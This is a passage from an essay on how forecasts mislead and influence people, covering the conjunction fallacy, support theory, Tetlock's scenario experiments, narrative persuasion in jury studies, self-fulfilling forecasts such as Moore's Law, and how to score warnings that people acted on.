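Tversky and Kahneman themselves found that rewording the question removes much of the effect. They asked other students to estimate how many men in the survey had had heart attacks, and how many were over 55 and had had one. Some answered in percentages and others in numbers out of 100 men. Some also first estimated how many of the men were over 55. The table shows how many students gave a higher figure for the combination than for heart attacks alone.

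| | Percentages | Numbers out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Without the extra question | 65% | 25% |
| With the extra question | 31% | 11% |

Someone who imagines 100 men can see that those over 55 with heart attacks are only some of those with heart attacks.

The psychologists Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer went further and argued that most of the apparent errors came from reasonable interpretations of an odd question. They focused mainly on Tversky and Kahneman's most famous example, Linda, a bright and outspoken woman of 31 who studied philosophy and cared about discrimination. Most people think she is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than a bank teller. Hertwig and Gigerenzer replied that "probable" can also mean plausible or believable, and that Linda is more believable as a feminist bank teller.

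Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, tested Hertwig and Kahneman's dispute, with Barbara Mellers as referee. Hertwig thought that asking for frequencies would remove the conjunction effect. He also thought that some people read "bank tellers and feminists" as everyone who is either one, so he proposed the clearer wordings "and are" and "who are". Asking for frequencies did not remove the effect on its own with any wording. With Hertwig's wordings, the effect disappeared only when the team also removed the unrelated statements listed alongside the important ones. Hertwig and Kahneman still interpreted the results differently.

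Twenty years later, *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, by Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues, repeated the work. The study found the effect again for Linda, with no sign that ambiguous wording explained it, but found no effect for a second character, James. FORRT's replication database lists the result as mixed in its entry *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*

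The error is therefore real but easy to remove when someone puts the short claim next to the long one and asks for numbers. But readers of a grand futures essay see the population boom only as part of the fusion story, and the author rarely asks them how many of 100 possible futures would contain it. In *Conjunction Fallacy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, suggests, as a simple precaution, counting the details that a favourite futurist adds to each prediction.

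Readers also have a good reason to like detail. Tversky and Kahneman point out that a forecast of 6 to 9 percent inflation can be more valuable than one of 3 to 12 percent, even though it is less likely to be right. A forecast has to risk being wrong to be useful, but people make a mistake when they treat its usefulness as a sign that it is probable.

### Imagining an outcome and listing the ways to reach it

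A forecast may persuade without a causal story. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 students before the 1976 American election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning rated his chances higher. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had been champion the year before. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but they did not predict more wins.

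Carroll also asked some students to explain the event they had imagined, and they answered much like those who had only imagined it. So picturing an outcome can make people judge it more probable, even without an explanation of how it would happen. This counts against the idea that people respond mainly to good reasoning, though these were simple events that students could picture without help. The economy of 2040 is much harder to picture, and people may need a causal story to do it.

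Imagining can change behaviour too. In 1982, Larry Gregory and his colleagues asked some homeowners to imagine themselves enjoying cable television, and gave others ordinary information about its benefits. About 47 percent of those who had imagined it later subscribed, compared with about 20 percent of the others.

In *Support Theory* (1994), Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler offered a general explanation. They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. If H is a hypothesis and A is the alternative, then

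judged probability of H = s(H) / (s(H) + s(A))

where s is the support for a description, or how strong the evidence for it seems. Listing the ways in which something could happen, which they called "unpacking", usually increases its support.

Suppose a reader assigns a support of 1 to a Spanish population above 60 million and a support of 4 to a smaller one. The judged probability of the larger population is then 1 / (1 + 4), or 20 percent. Adding "because of migration to new farms, a rise in births or anything else" to the description of the larger population doesn't change its meaning. But if the longer description doubles the support, the judged probability rises to 2 / (2 + 4), or 33 percent.

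People might take such a list as a hint from the researcher that its items are likely. To rule this out, Tversky and Koehler told people to take the last digit of their own phone number, which can't be a hint, and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children. The average estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100 percent.

Unpacking the alternative into the ways it could happen makes the original claim seem less likely. A grand futures essay usually unpacks only the future it predicts. Readers can partly correct for this by listing the ways fusion might fail before they judge the chance that it succeeds.

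### Tetlock's scenario exercises

Philip Tetlock tried something similar on his political experts. Scenario consultants claim to cure clients of overconfidence by having them imagine many futures in detail, and he wanted to see whether this works. Jason Collins, in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, describes one exercise from around the time of a referendum on Quebec's independence. The experts first judged how likely Canada was to break up, then gave probabilities for many detailed paths that combined separatist election victories, referendum results, economic downturns and different levels of hostility.

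The probabilities added up to 1 for the simple question, as they should, but to 1.58 on average for the detailed paths. The foxes' probabilities for those paths added up to 2.09, even though foxes usually forecast better than hedgehogs.

Scenario exercises normally end with participants adjusting their probabilities until they add up to 1. This adjustment did not restore the original judgments, and the foxes' accuracy fell to the hedgehogs' level. Econlib (2006) reports that in exercises on Canada and the Japanese economy, experts raised their probabilities for events that never happened. Foxes who specialised in the subject were the most affected. Hedgehogs did better because they dismissed the strange possibilities out of hand.

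Imagining detailed scenarios can make a forecast worse even after the forecaster rescales her probabilities to total 100 percent. In a hypothetical example, a forecaster starts with a 20 percent chance that Canada will break up and an 80 percent chance that it won't. After imagining a dozen vivid routes to a break-up, she gives them 78 percent in total but still gives 80 percent to Canada staying together. Dividing both by 1.58 makes the chance of a break-up 49 percent. Canada stayed together, so her squared error rises from 0.04 to 0.24.

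These exercises raised probabilities without raising confidence. As the consultants had promised, the experts became less sure of the future they had thought most likely. This made their forecasts worse, because that future came about. An exercise just before a real upheaval might have improved the forecasts. Two topics are too few to show how often loosening people's expectations helps.

### The case for scenarios

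Scenario planners can reply that Tetlock tested something they don't recommend. Many of them write scenarios to prepare an organisation for several futures and deliberately leave out probabilities. Their favourite example is the oil company Shell. In the early 1970s, Pierre Wack's team there wrote scenarios that included a sharp rise in oil prices. Wack later wrote that managers who had thought through such a rise reacted faster when prices jumped in 1973. That is plausible, but he was describing his own work, and nobody knows what Shell would have done without the scenarios.

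Controlled studies give the planners some support. Paul Schoemaker found in 1993 that business students usually gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities after working with scenarios, although scenarios that were too extreme could have the opposite effect. Wider ranges are usually an improvement, because people's ranges tend to be much too narrow. In an experiment with management students, Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf (2013) found that scenario planning made decisions depend less on the problem's wording. Shardul Phadnis and his colleagues (2015) found that transport experts came to prefer more flexible investments after using several scenarios. After using a single scenario, however, the experts' opinion of an investment shifted according to how well it suited that scenario.

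This evidence concerns confidence and decisions, not forecast accuracy. It also applies poorly to most grand futures essays, which tell one main story. Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is possible, but highly misleading as the main way to estimate probabilities. One reason is that scenarios favour outcomes reached through a chain of likely steps. A plan may have one clear path to success but many ways to fail, each too unlikely to seem worth describing.

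Tetlock and J. Peter Scoblic proposed combining the strengths of both methods by using scenarios to decide which questions to ask, and then asking good forecasters for the probabilities. *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, from the research organisation RAND and the forecasting site Metaculus, sets out a similar approach in five steps. Separating the two tasks makes sense because imagining futures and judging their probability seem to interfere with each other when the same person does both at once.

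### Evidence told as a story

Studies of mock juries best test whether a story persuades by being easy to follow, because researchers can rearrange the evidence without changing it. Pennington and Hastie (1987), in *Explanation-Based Decision Making*, played 130 students a summary of a real murder trial, with 50 statements for the prosecution and 50 for the defence. Each side's statements came either in the order the events happened or in the order witnesses mentioned them at the trial. The table shows how many students voted guilty.

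| | Defence as a story | Defence in witness order |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution as a story | 59% | 78% |
| Prosecution in witness order | 31% | 63% |

Every student heard the same 100 statements, but the share voting guilty changed by 47 percentage points depending on which side's statements were in story order. The students also thought a side's case was stronger when it was told in story order and weaker when the other side's was. They learned nothing new from the order, so the explanation that defends the forecasters in Istanbul doesn't apply here. Pennington and Hastie also theorized that jurors feel most confident when only one coherent story fits, and the strength ratings support this indirectly.

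Jurors also fill in the missing parts of a story. A science column from the Geophysical Institute in Alaska describes an earlier study in which Pennington and Hastie showed a film of a re-enacted murder trial to people called for jury duty. When these jurors explained their verdicts, 45 percent of the events they mentioned had never come up in the trial.

When both sides had a story, the two stories roughly cancelled each other out. Readers of a grand futures essay would therefore benefit from an equally well-written rival, but they rarely get one. *AI 2027* has two endings, one in which AI companies keep racing and one in which they slow down. Both follow the same story of extremely fast progress until well into 2027, so neither gives readers a vivid picture of AI progress stalling.

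Research on persuasion suggests that stories are less powerful than the jury study implies. *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) combined 77 experiments on films, television and radio. Compared with people who saw nothing relevant, audiences moved towards the story's message by 0.32 standard deviations (a measure of how much people normally differ) in their beliefs and 0.28 in their attitudes. The effects were about as large weeks later. But stories had no statistically significant advantage in 14 comparisons with messages that gave the same information without a story.

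Earlier findings are broadly similar. *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives* (2016) reports that narratives have modest correlations with beliefs (0.17) and attitudes (0.19). *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication* reports a correlation of only 0.06 and no significant effect for printed stories. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence* links statistics to changes in beliefs and attitudes, and stories to changes in intentions.

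Most of this research is about health or prejudice, and it measured whether people agreed with a message, not how probable they thought a future event was. Still, it gives little reason to think that readers of *AI 2027* will believe it much more than they would believe a dry report with the same content. Rahmani and colleagues suggest that the main advantage of stories may be that more people choose to watch or listen to them. That fits the grand futures essays too, since far more people read *AI 2027* than read the technical forecasts published with it.

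### Forecasts that help themselves come true

Forecasts win over readers long before anyone can check their dates. *Anticipations* sold well and helped bring Wells into the Fabian Society, an influential group of British socialists, in 1903. About two months after Lovins's essay appeared, two US Senate committees held a hearing on his ideas. Google hired Kurzweil in 2012, when his most important predicted dates were still decades away. A forecast that people take this seriously can affect whether it comes true.

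Moore's Law is the best-documented case of a forecast that helped bring about what it predicted. In 1965, Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year for a decade. In 1975 he changed this to every two years. A new generation of chips needs machines, chemicals and test equipment from many companies, all ready at the same time. From 1992 the American chip industry published a roadmap of what these companies needed to have ready and when, and from the late 1990s it did so with partners in Europe and Asia. Companies feared falling behind the schedule, so they tried to beat it. Moore said his law had become more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy.

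The roadmap can't fully explain the trend, which had already lasted more than 25 years when the first edition came out. The 2001 edition projected that processors would run at nearly 7 gigahertz by 2007, but fast ones that year ran at about 3. The shared schedule kept the number of components growing, but it couldn't stop faster chips from overheating.

This affects how much credit Moravec and Kurzweil deserve. They extended a trend that a huge industry was working to maintain. Kurzweil applied the same reasoning to life expectancy, where no industry could agree on a schedule and tell its suppliers to meet it.

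The singularity essays also influenced some of the people who went on to build AI. Shane Legg has said that reading *The Age of Spiritual Machines* helped convince him that humanlike AI could arrive within a few decades. He co-founded DeepMind in 2010, and he and his colleagues used a conference on the singularity to approach Peter Thiel, who became one of its first investors. Yudkowsky, who helped organise those conferences, later warned that AI would probably kill everyone. OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up AI, partly by getting people interested in it. Altman's remark was provocative and isn't a measurement of Yudkowsky's influence. Most of the university researchers who developed the neural networks behind the boom did not need essays about the singularity to do that work.

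Aschenbrenner started an investment fund in 2024, the year he published *Situational Awareness*, and by mid-2025 it managed more than $1.5 billion. The largest American technology companies spent roughly $400 billion in 2025, mostly on data centres, so the fund was far too small to cause the boom he had predicted. His ideas may have had more influence than his fund. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop human-level AI. Aschenbrenner had predicted such a project five months earlier, but the timing alone doesn't show that he inspired the recommendation, and Congress has not acted on it.

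*AI 2027* drew hundreds of thousands of readers within weeks, and Vice President JD Vance said in May 2025 that he had read it. Nobody has shown that it changed a decision. If it did, its story about a race with China could have persuaded officials either to slow AI development or to speed it up.

### Warnings that take credit

Lovins's influence in the Carter years is easier to examine. Carter made saving energy the centre of his 1977 energy plan. In 1979 he put solar panels on the White House roof and set a goal of getting 20 percent of the country's energy from renewable sources by 2000. Renewable energy was the part of Lovins's vision that most needed political help. But Ronald Reagan's government cut spending on solar research, and the country missed the goal by a wide margin.

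Efficiency did improve greatly, but Lovins can't take much credit for starting it. Congress passed the first fuel economy standards for cars in December 1975, ten months before his essay came out, and high oil prices also gave people a strong reason to save energy. He was a good observer of a change that had already begun, and perhaps helped it along.

*The Limits to Growth* had far more readers, selling millions of copies in about thirty languages. Sicco Mansholt, who was about to become president of the European Commission, cited the MIT work behind the book in a letter of February 1972 and urged Europe to stop making economic growth its main goal. European governments didn't follow his advice. World population growth did slow, but its rate had peaked in the 1960s, before the book appeared. No country adopted the limits on industrial growth in the book's stabilized world, so its authors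 can't say that governments avoided a collapse by following their advice.

The book may have had its greatest effect in China. The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh traced how Song Jian, a missile scientist, learned of European population models inspired by the Club of Rome and built his own. He calculated that China would have more than four billion people by 2080 if women kept having three children each. His figures helped make the case for the one-child policy, although other scholars think the leadership had largely decided on it already. Officials enforced the policy with fines and, in many places, with forced abortions and sterilisations.

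The Chinese government later said that the one-child policy had prevented 400 million births. But births had already fallen from nearly six per woman in 1970 to fewer than three in 1979, before the policy took full effect, and birth rates also kept falling in other Asian countries that had no such policy. Many demographers therefore think the government's figure is far too high. The warning about population growth did serious harm because people believed it, even though much of the change it called for would probably have happened anyway.

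### Scoring a forecast that people acted on

Suppose an engineer warns a town that its dam is weak, and the townspeople think there is a 50 percent chance she is right. A weak dam has an 80 percent chance of bursting within ten years if nobody repairs it, and a 10 percent chance if the town does. A sound dam won't burst. Ten years later, the dam is still standing.

| What the town did | Chance that the dam was weak, given that it held |
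|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 17% |
| Repaired it | 0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 47% |

The dam's survival is strong evidence against the engineer's warning if the town did nothing, but almost no evidence if the town made repairs. It doesn't make her warning more likely to have been right in either case. To show that she saved the town, someone would need other evidence, such as deep cracks that the repair crew found inside the wall.

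The ozone layer is a case with this kind of evidence. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases used in refrigerators and spray cans would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. Aircraft measurements over Antarctica in 1987 confirmed that chlorine from these gases was destroying ozone there. Governments agreed that year to cut production, and the amount of this chlorine in the air has been falling since the 1990s. Researchers could measure the danger, the response and the result separately, partly because the warning was about one group of gases rather than the future of civilisation.

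An ordinary Brier score works badly in such cases. If the engineer gave the dam an 80 percent chance of bursting and the town repaired it in time, her squared error is 0.64, even if she was right about the danger. Excluding every forecast that people acted on would be no better, because the author of any failed warning could then claim that people had acted on it.

Authors can reduce the problem by giving two probabilities, one for what happens if people ignore the forecast and one for what happens if they act on it, and by saying what would count as acting. A grader can then score the probability whose condition was met. Lifland and his colleagues partly do this when they say that AI will probably be able to replace a company's human researchers in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows progress. If AI can't do this by the end of 2027, a grader will first have to find out whether anyone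 deliberately slowed progress, and by how much.
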